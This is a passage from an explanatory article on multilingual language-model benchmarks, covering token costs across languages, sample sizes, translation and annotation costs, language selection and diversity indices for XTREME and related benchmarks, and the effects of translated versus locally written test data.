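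Researchers at Google and DeepMind didn't have enough computing to fine-tune mT5 for the two new retrieval tasks. Instead, they took a copy already fine-tuned on English question answering and averaged its internal vectors, without further training. It scored 24.7 on LAReQA, 16 points below the much smaller XLM-R, which they had fine-tuned for the task. The people for whom Hu and colleagues wrote the rule could hardly be expected to train a model that was too large for these researchers to fine-tune.

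In Mewsli-X, a model matches a name in a news article to a description of the person, place or other entity it refers to. About 12 million entities had a Wikipedia page in at least one of the benchmark's 50 languages. A model has to turn every candidate description into a vector before it can search them, so using them all would have meant encoding 800 descriptions for each of the 15,000 test questions. Searching only the 9,647 correct answers would have taken little compute but been unrealistic. Ruder's team settled on a million candidates, or 67 per question. This probably also makes the task easier than searching all 12 million, because fewer wrong descriptions compete with the right one.

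### Paying by the token

Researchers who prompt a finished model pay for inference, the computing it does to produce answers. The cost grows with the number of questions, languages, prompt wordings and repeats. Bajpai's team, for example, ran each question ten times, which multiplied the cost by ten.

Companies usually charge by the token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single byte, depending on the program that splits the text, called a tokenizer. Most tokenizers start from single bytes and merge sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, so a common English word ends up as one token. Text in languages that are rare in the sample stays in small pieces. The script can make this worse, since a Telugu or Amharic letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding, compared with one for an unaccented Latin letter.

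*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as English for the same content in the ChatGPT of the time. A news summarization test cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic. Because the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once, most test items in those two languages left no room in the prompt for even one worked example. Such examples generally raised ChatGPT's scores in other languages, so testers who wanted to compare languages on equal terms had to omit them in every language.

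The team trained new tokenizers on the same content in each script to test whether unbalanced training data was the only cause. Differences between scripts remained even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so balancing the data would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Tokenizers have improved since then, though not evenly. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in 124 translations of the same English news articles. Depending on the tokenizer, the median translation needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as the English. Khmer ranged from 2.4 times with Google's Gemma 3 to 14.3 times with a Mistral tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) tested o200k, the tokenizer OpenAI uses for its GPT-5 models, on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Amharic needed 6.8 times as many tokens as English, Yoruba 3.1 times and Bengali 1.7 times.

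These ratios depend on the text and on how tokens are counted. For Yoruba with the same tokenizer, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a ratio of 2.37 on programming lessons, which keep some terms in English. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports only 1.85, partly because it compares tokens per word. A per-word ratio understates the extra tokens needed when a language uses more and shorter words than English to say the same thing, and overstates them when its words are long, as in Zulu. The ratio for whole texts is therefore the right one for a benchmark budget.

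A low token count can also be misleading, because the tokenizer may have discarded text, and no model can be tested on text it doesn't receive. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, report that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with an early GPT tokenizer but less than half as many as English with mBERT's. This is probably because mBERT's tokenizer replaces a whole word with a single "unknown" token when it lacks the characters. Câmara found the same fault in a Portuguese tokenizer and left the affected languages out of the results.

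Extra tokens also make fine-tuning slower. *The Token Tax* (Lundin et al., 2025) calculates that doubling the tokens quadruples the training cost, because a model compares every token with every other. That estimate is too high for most benchmark tasks. Serval notes that for a pair of short sentences, these comparisons are only a small part of a model's computing, so doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost. Either way, the extra cost falls mostly on researchers working on low-resource languages, whom the one-GPU rule was meant to help.

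### An example at 2026 prices

The cost of testing a model in one language is roughly

cost = *q* × *k* × (*r* × *n* × *p* + *s* × *m* × *P*)

where *q* is the number of questions and *k* the number of times the tester asks each one. A question takes *n* tokens in English and the answer takes *m*. The prices per token are *p* for input and *P* for output. The ratios *r* and *s* show how many more tokens the question and the answer take in the language under test.

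The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's flagship at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose an exam has 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU, with each question taking 150 tokens in English and the model writing 500 tokens of reasoning and answer for each. OpenAI rejects requests to turn the reasoning off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), so testers can't save money that way. The table uses Câmara's ratios for o200k, although GPT-6.2 may have a different tokenizer.

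| Language | Token ratio | Cost if the model reasons in English | Cost if it reasons in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | $297 | $297 |
| Bengali | 1.7 | $309 | $505 |
| Yoruba | 3.1 | $332 | $920 |
| Amharic | 6.8 | $394 | $2,018 |

Most of the money is spent on output, so the model's reasoning language affects the cost more than the language of the questions does. Testing in Amharic costs a third more than testing in English if the model reasons in English, and almost seven times as much if it reasons in Amharic. Testers who require answers and explanations in the local language pay the higher price, but their tests are closer to how local people would use the model.

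With an average ratio of 2, running the same exam in 42 languages would cost between $13,000 and $25,000 for one model. Submitting the questions as a batch, without requiring immediate answers, halves the price. With that discount, asking each question ten times would cost between $66,000 and $125,000.

Using a cheaper model reduces the total cost far more than using a better tokenizer. At the June 2026 prices in Somide's study, Gemma 4 costs $0.39 per million input tokens and $0.97 per million output tokens, and its ratio for Amharic is 2.47. If it wrote answers of the same length, the Amharic exam would cost about $19, including reasoning. A researcher with little money can therefore test small open models in many languages, but may have to rely on the companies' own figures for the largest models.

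Price per token is a poor way to compare the cost of running a benchmark on different companies' models. Serval found that the tokenizer of Anthropic's newest Claude models split an English text into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers split it into 52,000 to 54,000. At equal prices per token, the same English test would cost about 60% more on those models.

GPT-6.2 Astra accepts about a million tokens, so prompts in most languages now have room for worked examples. Long documents can still be expensive, because OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, according to TrustList. At 6.8 Amharic tokens per English token, an Amharic document crosses that threshold once its English version is longer than 40,000 tokens.

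### Testing on fewer questions

A tester can also save money by asking fewer questions. Global MMLU Lite, for example, has 400 questions per language instead of about 14,000, which would cut the costs in the table by 97%.

A smaller test ranks models with less certainty. When two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share *d* of *n* questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*). With *d* at 10%, the margin is 3.1 points for 400 questions and 0.5 for 14,000. The 400-question version could thus separate Claude Fable 5.1 from the cheaper Sonnet 5, which scored five points lower on Global MMLU, but not from Fable 5.1's predecessor, which scored 0.4 points lower. Separating Fable 5.1 from its predecessor would take 24,000 questions at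 the same rate of disagreement.

Averaging over many languages narrows the margin of error, but by less than it would if the answers were independent. The questions are the same in each language, so one that happens to favour a model may favour it in all of them. Averaging doesn't help rank models within a single language, such as Yoruba.

Designers can do better than a random sample by choosing the questions that best separated earlier models. This works as long as new models resemble the old ones. It is riskier across languages, because a question that separates models in English may be mistranslated in Yoruba, and few models have been good enough in Yoruba to show which questions are informative in that language.

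Shrinking the document collections also reduces the compute needed to run search tasks. For MMTEB, Enevoldsen's team shrank large collections by keeping the wrong documents that models were most likely to confuse with the right ones. This preserves more of the difficulty than removing documents at random, although the choice of documents depends on the models used to find them.

### The cost of making the data

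Running a test is often cheaper than creating one. For MultiCheckList, a set of template questions, Ruder and colleagues paid $4,360 to have about 550 words translated into each of 49 languages, which is $89 per language, or roughly 16 cents a word. The actual cost per word was slightly lower because some languages needed extra templates, such as Russian, which took 1,043 words. A program then used the templates to generate 200 cases for each of the six tests in every language, for a total of 60,000 cases at about seven cents each.

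Ordinary questions can't share words this way. At 16 cents a word, translating 400 exam questions of 100 words each would cost about $6,500 per language. Translating all 14,000 would cost about $225,000, hundreds of times the cost of running them through GPT-6.2 Astra once. Ruder and colleagues called translating a whole existing test suite into 50 languages "prohibitively expensive". Even their templates took a lot of work, because translators had to write separate versions for grammatical gender and for words that change their endings. They recommend using templates that handle word endings automatically and working closely with native speakers.

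Labelling costs still more, because several people have to judge each item. SuperGLUE's annotators earned an average of $23.75 an hour. At that rate, having five people each label the same 1,000 items, at a minute per item, would cost about $2,000 for one language and $100,000 for 50, not including the cost of writing the items. Pay rates vary widely between countries, and finding five qualified speakers of a language with few speakers may be harder than paying them. XTREME-UP, a later benchmark, bases the size of its training data on how much annotators can label in a fixed number of hours, to reflect the scarcity of their time.

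## Language coverage: which languages are chosen and how

Each language in a benchmark needs its own translators or annotators, so designers can afford to include only a small fraction of the world's roughly 6,900 languages. Language coverage has three aspects: number (how many languages have any test data), variety (how much those languages differ in grammar, ancestry and script) and depth (how thoroughly the benchmark tests each one). For example, including Danish, Norwegian and Swedish adds three languages but very little variety, and a collection that tests 200 languages only on translation has almost no depth.

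The number of languages covered depends on what counts as a language. mBERT's makers listed 104 languages, but *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity* (Samardžić, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reports 97 after matching the names to standard language codes. Counting dialects raises the number. DIALECTBENCH covers 281 language varieties, according to *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025). Dialects can also be much harder for models than standard languages. The same paper reports that the best commercial models scored only about halfway between guessing and a perfect result on a common-sense test in South Slavic dialects.

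### How XTREME chose its 40 languages

Hu and colleagues started from the 100 Wikipedias that had the most articles in December 2019. They kept the languages with test data in at least three of their datasets. By their account this left 19, mostly major world languages or members of the Indo-European family, whose languages, including English, Russian and Hindi, share a common ancestor. They then added 21 languages from less represented families, each with test data in at least one dataset, and chose two per family where possible. Of the 40 languages, 38 belong to 12 families, and Hu and colleagues treat the other two, Basque and Korean, as isolates, languages with no known relatives.

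These counts don't match the list of languages in their appendix, which shows that 31 of the 40 languages have test data in at least three datasets and 19 have it in at least four. If the threshold was four datasets, the 21 languages added later include Afrikaans, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese, Bengali, Marathi and Persian, which all belong to the best represented family. If it was three, only nine languages were left to add, and eight of those come from other families, which fits the description of the second step better.

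The selection started with languages that had available data, then sought variety among them. Linguists call choosing languages by available data convenience sampling. It left 16 Indo-European languages among the 40 and none indigenous to the Americas or Australia. Seeking variety was still worthwhile because scores differed by language family. XLM-R generally did better on Indo-European languages than on Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba. Chinese and Japanese each had more than a million Wikipedia articles, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the gap. Hu and colleagues suspect that the way the model split text into pieces contributed to it.

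XTREME was weaker on depth, with test data for only 160 of the 360 possible combinations of its 40 languages and nine datasets (44%). The overall score averages the languages within each dataset and then averages the datasets, so some languages count far more than others. German is in eight datasets, several of which have few languages, and makes up nearly 9% of the score. Burmese is only in the name recognition data, where it is one of 40 languages, and makes up about 0.3%, so a model could lose less by failing completely in Burmese than by getting slightly worse in German.

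### The requirement for enough text

XTREME's fifth principle is that a language should have enough monolingual text for a model to learn useful representations in pretraining. Hu and colleagues set no minimum amount, but in practice they chose only languages with one of the 100 largest Wikipedias. These include English, with 5.98 million articles, and Yoruba, with about 30,000. The number of articles is a crude measure, since articles vary in length and most web text is outside Wikipedia, but Hu and colleagues found similar correlations with model scores when they counted Wikipedia's words instead.

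The rule is meant to exclude languages that a model wasn't pretrained on, because a low score in them is weak evidence about transfer. XCOPA, the test of cause and effect, includes Haitian Creole and a variety of Quechua, and its creators report that neither mBERT nor XLM-R was pretrained on them. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) regrouped the published scores by type of grammar. XLM-R averaged 52.7, close to the 50 expected from guessing, on the two XCOPA languages that their reference work doesn't classify, apparently Haitian Creole and Quechua. It averaged about 73 on the other nine.

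One objection to choosing languages by their amount of text is that it excludes the people whom transfer should help most. Speakers of languages with little text usually have no labelled data either, so borrowing from English may be their only option. Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) argue in *XCOPA* that such a benchmark will also overestimate how well a model does across languages in general, because languages with plenty of digital text tend to come from a few families and regions, which makes transfer between them easier. They also tried adapting models to Quechua and Haitian Creole with only a small body of text or a bilingual dictionary, and report substantial improvements over guessing. Tests in these languages can therefore usefully measure how well a method copes with very little text.

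The rule is reasonable for a benchmark that compares how well models transfer between languages they were trained on. But it undermines any claim about the world's languages, because the cut-off at 100 Wikipedias excludes more than 98% of them.

In 2021, Ruder and colleagues relaxed the rule without restating it. XTREME-R added ten languages, including Wolof, a West African language with about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, Cusco Quechua with 20,000, and Haitian Creole with 60,000. Haitian Creole had more articles than Swahili or Yoruba, both already in XTREME, so it probably wasn't left out for lack of text. The other seven additions were Lithuanian, Polish, Ukrainian, Romanian, Punjabi, Gujarati and Azerbaijani.

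XTREME-R has little test data for the three low-resource languages it added. Wolof and Haitian Creole each appear in one of its ten datasets, and Quechua appears in two. The only dataset for Haitian Creole is XCOPA, which has 500 questions with two possible answers each. Random guessing would score 50, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so XCOPA can distinguish a fairly good model from guessing but can't separate two similar models. Diagnostic questions translated into all 50 languages add some evidence, but they don't count toward the main score. Overall, the benchmark gained languages but its coverage became sparser, with test data for 197 of its 500 combinations of language and dataset (39%).

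Languages with poor scores can still become useful to a benchmark later, because those scores have the most room to rise. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that models were improving fastest in low-resource languages, and noted that a fixed benchmark of high-resource languages would have missed this.

### The diversity indices

To compare the variety of different benchmarks, Ponti and colleagues proposed three indices. The typology index uses 103 yes-or-no features of grammar, such as whether objects follow verbs. For each feature, take the share *p* of the benchmark's languages that have it and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly the languages are split:

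*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The typology index is the average over all the features:

typology index = (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*₁₀₃) / 103

Suppose a benchmark has 40 languages. If 20 of them have a feature, *p* is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible. If only one language has it, *p* is 0.025 and the entropy is about 0.17 bits. If all 40 languages have the feature, or none do, the entropy is zero.

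The family index is simpler:

family index = number of distinct families / number of languages

The family index is 1 when every language comes from a different family, as in XCOPA. The geography index is the entropy of the languages' distribution over six large regions of the world. XQuAD, MLQA and PAWS-X, three of XTREME's nine datasets, score zero on this index because all their languages come from Eurasia.

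Ruder and colleagues published the first two indices for three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table let readers check their family values against the number of families, with each isolate counted as its own family.

| Benchmark | Languages | Typology index | Family index | Families | Families / languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREME | 40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 14 | 0.35 |
| XTREME-R | 50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 16 | 0.32 |
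| XGLUE | 19 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 | 0.37 |

The published family values for XTREME and XTREME-R are slightly too high for the families the team lists. Counting one extra family for each benchmark would explain the mismatch, since 15/40 and 17/50 give the published values. Leaving out English would not explain it, since that gives 0.36 and 0.33. Correcting the values doesn't change which of the two benchmarks scores higher, but it puts both below XGLUE's 0.37.

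The published typology and geography values seem to use different units. Samardžić and colleagues recalculated the typology index and got 0.612 for XTREME and 0.517 for XGLUE. Across the datasets that both teams measured, the older values are about 0.69 times the newer ones, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The older calculations therefore probably used natural logarithms, which give a maximum of 0.69, although the published tables state a range from 0 to 1. On that scale, XTREME's 0.43 is about 62% of the maximum. The geography values, however, only make sense with base-2 logarithms. XCOPA has seven languages from Eurasia and one from each of four other regions, which gives the published value of 1.67 with base-2 logarithms but 1.16 with natural logarithms. Anyone comparing a new benchmark with these figures should recalculate them all with one program.

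### Why adding languages can lower an index

XTREME-R has ten more languages than XTREME and scores lower on both indices. The family index, which divides the number of families by the number of languages, fell because only two of the ten additions, Haitian Creole and Quechua, brought in a new family. (Ruder's team treat creoles as a family for simplicity.) The additions therefore contributed 0.20 new families per language, below XTREME's 0.35.

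The typology index falls when new languages resemble those already common in the benchmark. If 10 of 40 languages have a feature, its entropy is 0.81 bits. Adding ten languages that all lack it lowers the share from 25% to 20% and the entropy to 0.72 bits. Six of XTREME-R's ten additions were Indo-European, which raised that family's share of the benchmark from 40% to 44%. The index fell only from 0.43 to 0.42, which may be partly rounding.

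Ponti and colleagues intended their indices to measure diversity independently of sample size. The family index can't do this, because there are far fewer language families than languages. A benchmark with one language has a family index of 1, while one with 219 languages from 29 families, twice as many families as XTREME, has an index of 0.13.

A lower index also doesn't make a benchmark less useful. Adding Polish doesn't change the Tamil results, and it gives Polish speakers results for their own language. It does change what the average means, by giving more weight to languages of a common type. The indices are best used to judge whether an average score is representative, and are a poor reason to leave a language out.

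More seriously, they measure balance rather than the number of different types. Two languages that differed on all 103 features would have a typology index of 1 bit, the maximum, and so would a benchmark with 20 near-copies of each. The average distance between pairs of languages, which some researchers prefer, has the same weakness, because about half the pairs in the larger benchmark would be as far apart as possible.

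### Claims of typological diversity

Researchers often justify a choice of languages by calling it "typologically diverse". Ploeger and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of natural language processing papers and found 110 that made this claim, with no shared definition of the term. Many papers gave no justification for the claim, others pointed to the number of language families, and four didn't name their languages. Those that did used a median of 11 languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common, and no language of the Americas was in more than ten papers. The least diverse selection was English, French and Spanish.

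Ploeger's team names XTREME-R as an example of justifying a selection afterwards. Ruder's team reported the indices of its 50 languages but didn't say whether it had used them to choose the languages. Ploeger's team grouped the languages by whether their words change mainly through suffixes or prefixes. Most of the languages in every task were strongly suffixing, and none in the benchmark was strongly prefixing.

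To see whether this skew inflates scores, they averaged within each type of language first and then across the types. XLM-R's score fell on eight of the ten tasks, typically by two or three points. It fell by 12.4 on Tatoeba and 9.5 on Mewsli-X, and barely changed on the question-answering sets XQuAD and MLQA. The large drops may overstate the effect of the skew. On Mewsli-X, ten of the 11 languages were strongly suffixing and averaged 47.9, while the eleventh scored 24.6 and received half the weight after the change. Its low score could come from its grammar, its script or a shortage of text. XTREME-R has too few languages of the rarer types to measure how well models handle them.

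The number of language families in a benchmark is an imperfect measure of its diversity, because related languages can differ a lot and unrelated ones can be alike. On a scale of grammatical distance that starts at zero, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. Spanish is therefore almost as far from Danish as Japanese is, although Danish and Spanish are both Indo-European. A second study, *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024), used Grambank, a database of grammatical features in 2,467 language varieties. For 32% of these varieties, the most similar language belonged to a different family.

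They propose choosing languages directly by grammar instead. One of their methods, MaxMin, starts with the language farthest from all the others and adds the one farthest from it. It then repeatedly adds the language whose nearest neighbour in the sample is farthest away, which keeps out near-copies. For samples of 20 languages, they calculated the average entropy in bits, as in the typology index but with Grambank's features.

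| How the 20 languages were chosen | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| The languages that earlier papers used most | 0.65 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| At random, spread over families | 0.69 |
| MaxMin | 0.82 |

Choosing languages from different families was hardly better than choosing at random, and the usual languages were slightly worse than a random choice. Results on the usual languages can also greatly overstate how well a model handles other languages. The same study tested models on Taxi1500, which involves classifying Bible verses by topic in more than 1,500 languages. XLM-R Large scored 59.7% on the 20 usual languages but averaged 10.1% over 1,506 languages, below the roughly 17% expected from guessing among the six topics.

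However, that result reflects XLM-R's training text more than the languages' grammar. The model was pretrained on 100 languages, so it had seen no text in more than 1,400 of the test languages. MaxMin's sample gave 13.6%, while random samples averaged 12.4%, slightly closer to the true figure, though single draws varied by several points. The experiment is strong evidence against testing only the usual languages, but weak evidence that choosing by grammar beats choosing at random. Designers also can't always use the languages MaxMin picks, because they need test data and speakers for each one. MaxMin is more practical for deciding which language to add next.

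To show which kinds of language a benchmark lacks, Samardžić and colleagues compared datasets with a reference sample of 89 languages from 51 families. Besides the typology index, they measured average word length, a rough guide to how much grammar a language puts into each word. They sorted each dataset's languages by word length and scored the overlap with the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

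| Collection | Languages | Families | Typology index (bits) | Word-length match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible translations | 103 | 30 | 0.649 | 0.534 |
| TyDiQA | 11 | 10 | 0.626 | 0.525 |
| XTREME | 40 | 14 | 0.612 | 0.457 |
| XCOPA | 11 | 11 | 0.586 | 0.608 |
| mBERT's pretraining text | 97 | 15 | 0.559 | 0.603 |
| XNLI | 15 | 7 | 0.557 | 0.598 |
| XGLUE | 19 | 7 | 0.517 | 0.504 |

TyDiQA's 11 languages are more varied in syntax than the 97 on which mBERT was trained. XTREME does well on syntax but has the poorest word-length match of the nine collections measured, because it has no languages with very long words and too many with words of middling length. Languages with very long words are hard to include because, of the 12 in the reference sample with an average word length above seven characters, ten are extinct, endangered or vulnerable.

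These measures depend on incomplete databases. In the database behind the typology index, about 40% of the values its software returns are guesses copied from the closest language, which probably makes languages look more alike than they are. Word length avoids the gaps but only approximates grammar. For example, Turkish has words of moderate length, although it is the most complex language by the team's other measure. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found that the field still lacked a systematic way to measure typological diversity. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) found the same pattern of more languages with less variety in tests of models that handle images and text, where a collection with 36 languages was much less diverse than some smaller ones.

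### How much testing each language gets

The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues has the fullest count of language coverage across benchmarks. They collected 51 multilingual benchmarks from papers, leaderboards and online repositories. Because 22 of these reuse or combine other people's datasets, they counted each pairing of a dataset and a language only once. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted each dataset's languages and other properties from the papers, with supporting passages, and people checked the results against the sources. They found 242 datasets, covering 219 languages in total.

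The languages belong to 29 families. Indo-European is the largest, with 83 languages, or 38%. Atlantic-Congo, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, is second with 39, nearly all included because of benchmarks made specifically for Africa. By region, 62 of the languages covered are from sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe, 43 from South Asia, 14 from the Americas, nine from Central Asia and two from Oceania, where more than 1,400 languages are spoken.

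Whether a 38% share for Indo-European languages is too large depends on what a benchmark should represent. These languages are a small minority of the world's languages, but nearly half of all people speak one as their first language. A benchmark meant to show how well a model serves most users could justify a larger share than one meant to show how well its methods generalise.

Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in 19 or more datasets. Other languages appear in only one, so their results can't be checked against a second dataset. The audit counts 48 of these among 219 languages, which is 22%, but gives the share as 37% in one place and 36% in others, which would be about 80 languages. The abstract applies the 36% to languages found in a single benchmark, which can contain several datasets. Both figures could be right if they count different things, but the audit doesn't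 say whether they do. The share of languages with no independent second test is therefore somewhere between 22% and 37%.

For depth, the team used Joshi and colleagues' 2020 classification, which sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have, from class 0 (the "Left-Behinds") to class 5 (the "Winners"). Classes 0 and 1 make up 65% of the 219 languages and class 5 only 5%, so low-resource languages appear at first to be well covered.

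The audit sorts tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, mathematics and safety. The ten Winners have tests in a median of 14 categories. Most of the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 have tests in only one to three categories, usually from a single benchmark. For the Left-Behinds, translation accounts for 29% of the entries (an entry is one dataset in one language), and sentiment and other classification for 25%. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1% each. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had tested its model in a Left-Behind language even if it had only tested translation.

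Safety tests are scarce in all languages. The audit counts roughly 25 entries in total, which seems too low, since its own figures imply about that many for the Winners alone (7% of 360). Nearly all are in languages with more data, so developers have almost no way to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Wolof.

The audit covers only multilingual benchmarks, so it probably understates depth for some languages. Hungarian, Czech and Polish each have large test suites of their own, as Vintar and colleagues describe, and BenCzechMark has 50 tasks. Languages in the lowest classes are much less likely to have such suites, so including single-language benchmarks would probably widen the gap between them and languages such as Czech.

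## Translated and locally written test data

Most benchmarks that cover dozens of languages rely on translation. In the October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the dataset-language pairs used text translated from English. People had written 36% in the language itself and partly adapted the other 8% from English originals. A designer can write a test once in English and pay to have it translated, which gives every language the same questions and makes scores easier to compare. Finding writers in every language instead produces questions that speakers might actually ask, in words they would use.

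### The case for each method

XTREME contains both translated and locally written test data. XNLI and XQuAD have the same examples in every language, translated from English. For TyDi QA, people wrote questions separately in each language, without seeing the answers. Not seeing the answers changes the wording a good deal. Someone who has just read "The museum closed in 1994 for lack of funds" will probably ask why the museum closed, while someone who hasn't read it might ask what became of the museum, which a model can't answer by matching words. Hu and colleagues report that TyDi QA's questions overlap with their passages about a third as much as XQuAD's do.

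MLQA is a compromise, with translated questions about passages that Wikipedia already had in both languages.

The argument for translation concerns the transfer gap, such as the difference between a model's English and Swahili scores. This difference is informative about the model only if the two tests are equally hard. Tests written by separate groups will differ in difficulty by an unknown amount, whereas a good translation keeps the difficulty of the original. If these premises hold, measuring a transfer gap requires parallel questions.

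Parallel questions also let a tester compare a model's answers to the same item in different languages. On XNLI's development set, mBERT was right in other languages on 71.8% of the items it got right in English, and did no better than guessing on those it got wrong in English. On XQuAD, it was right in other languages on about 60% of the items it got right in English and about 20% of those it got wrong. TyDi QA doesn't allow this comparison because none of its items exists in two languages.

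The argument for writing test data locally is that a Telugu test should measure how well a model serves people who write Telugu. Those users ask about their own surroundings in natural Telugu. A test translated from English keeps traces of English phrasing and covers topics that interested its English writers, so its score can be misleading even if the translators made no mistakes.

Each argument relies on an assumption that doesn't always hold. Translation can change the difficulty of a test, as the doubtful labels in the Chinese part of XNLI show. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that local authors can also produce a culturally shallow test by writing factual questions in their own language straight from Wikipedia.

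Avoiding translation explains little of TyDi QA's greater difficulty. XLM-R scored 15 points lower on TyDiQA-GoldP than on XQuAD in English, where neither test involves translation. The gap must come from other differences, such as how people wrote the questions and TyDiQA-GoldP's much smaller training set. A designer could have English speakers write questions without seeing the answers and then translate the questions.

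### Translationese and the pseudo test sets

Translationese is the unnatural wording that translation leaves in a text. Hu and colleagues note that it has a less varied vocabulary than ordinary writing, and that scores on even professionally translated test data may therefore understate what a model can do.

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) describes how translating the two sentences of an inference pair separately can leave them with fewer words in common than the English originals. For example, if both English sentences contain "cancelled", a translator into Spanish might use "canceló" in one and "suspendió" in the other. Both translations are correct, but the pair becomes harder because models rely heavily on shared words to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

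Machine translation introduces its own patterns into text, and Hu and colleagues measured their effect. To compare all 40 languages on more tasks, they translated the English XNLI and XQuAD tests with an in-house system and called the results pseudo test sets. For XQuAD, they also had to track the answer's position in each passage. They put markup tags around the answer, because the system often dropped quotation marks, and so recovered more than 97% of the answers.

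They then compared machine and professional translations in the languages that had both. The table gives the averages for two versions of mBERT, one trained on English examples and the other on machine translations of them.

| Test | Training data | Professional translation | Machine translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, accuracy | English | 64.3 | 66.7 | +2.4 |
| XQuAD, F1 | English | 62.6 | 59.7 | −2.9 |
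| XQuAD, exact match | English | 47.2 | 47.0 | −0.2 |
| XQuAD, F1 | Translated | 68.7 | 72.7 | +4.0 |
| XQuAD, exact match | Translated | 54.6 | 61.3 | +6.7 |

Errors of two or three points are tolerable if the aim is a rough picture of which languages a model handles badly. No fixed correction would remove them, because they go in opposite directions on the two tasks, and on XNLI they range from 0.9 points too low in Turkish to 7.3 points too high in Urdu.

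The machine-translated pseudo test sets are unsafe for ranking models. The model trained on translated data leads the other by 6.1 F1 points on the professional translations, but by 13.0 on the machine translations. Its training data came from the same translation system that produced the test, and Hu and colleagues conclude that such models exploit the biases of translationese.

Most of the jump comes from Thai, where the model trained on translations scored 36.9 on the professionally translated version and 79.5 on the machine-translated one. Hu and colleagues don't explain this. Thai puts no spaces between words, so the translators and the system may have divided the text differently. Without Thai, that model's average F1 is nearly the same on both versions, but its lead over the model trained in English still grows from 7.3 points to 10.2, because the English-trained model does worse on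 machine-translated text. Most of the top systems on XTREME's leaderboard had been trained on machine translations, so a ranking on pseudo test sets would have favoured them over models that relied on transfer alone.

### Tests translated by current models

Machine translation has improved since 2020, and people now have trouble telling its output from professional work in some languages. *MuBench* used GPT-4o to translate English tests into 60 other languages, translate each item back into English, score how well the meaning had survived, and redo items with low scores. Human raters compared 100 of its MMLU questions in each of nine languages with OpenAI's professional translations of MMLU. On a five-point scale for meaning, the machine translations averaged 4.71 and the professional ones 4.74. The machine translations were clearly worse only in Chinese, at 3.85 against 4.31. All nine languages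 have plenty of text, so the scores are weak evidence about translation into languages such as Hausa or Shona.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that models are measurably less accurate on questions with translation errors. The effect remained after they controlled for faults in the English original and for whether the model could answer the question in English.

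*Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes an automatic method that produced better Ukrainian, Romanian and Lithuanian versions of MMLU than those in Global MMLU, as judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Global MMLU versions are a modest standard. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) started from Google Translate output in 41 languages. Professionals translated or edited questions in 14 of them, and volunteers edited questions in 11, including Ukrainian and Romanian. A language could qualify for the volunteer-edited group with as few as 50 human-translated questions out of about 14,000. The other 16 languages, including Lithuanian, Igbo, Hausa and Somali, have only machine translations. An average score over Global MMLU's 42 languages therefore depends partly on text that people may not have checked.

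*Recovered in Translation* also reports that models scored higher on its versions, and takes this as further evidence of their quality. This is weak evidence, since mBERT also scored higher on XTREME's machine-translated XNLI than on the professionally translated version.

Their gains were largest on Winogrande, a test in which the model fills a gap with one of two nouns. The evidence is also better there because the team identified a specific fault. In English, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" contains no grammatical clue to the answer. In French, "trop grand" agrees with "trophée" and "trop grande" with "valise", so a careless translation reveals the answer. A reviewer who checks only whether the sentence reads well in French would miss this.

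### Cultural content

Even a perfect Swahili translation of a question about American law still tests knowledge of American law. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators read 2,850 English questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them thought it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

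By that rule, 792 questions (28%) were sensitive and 2,058 were neutral. Among the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Nearly three quarters of those about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

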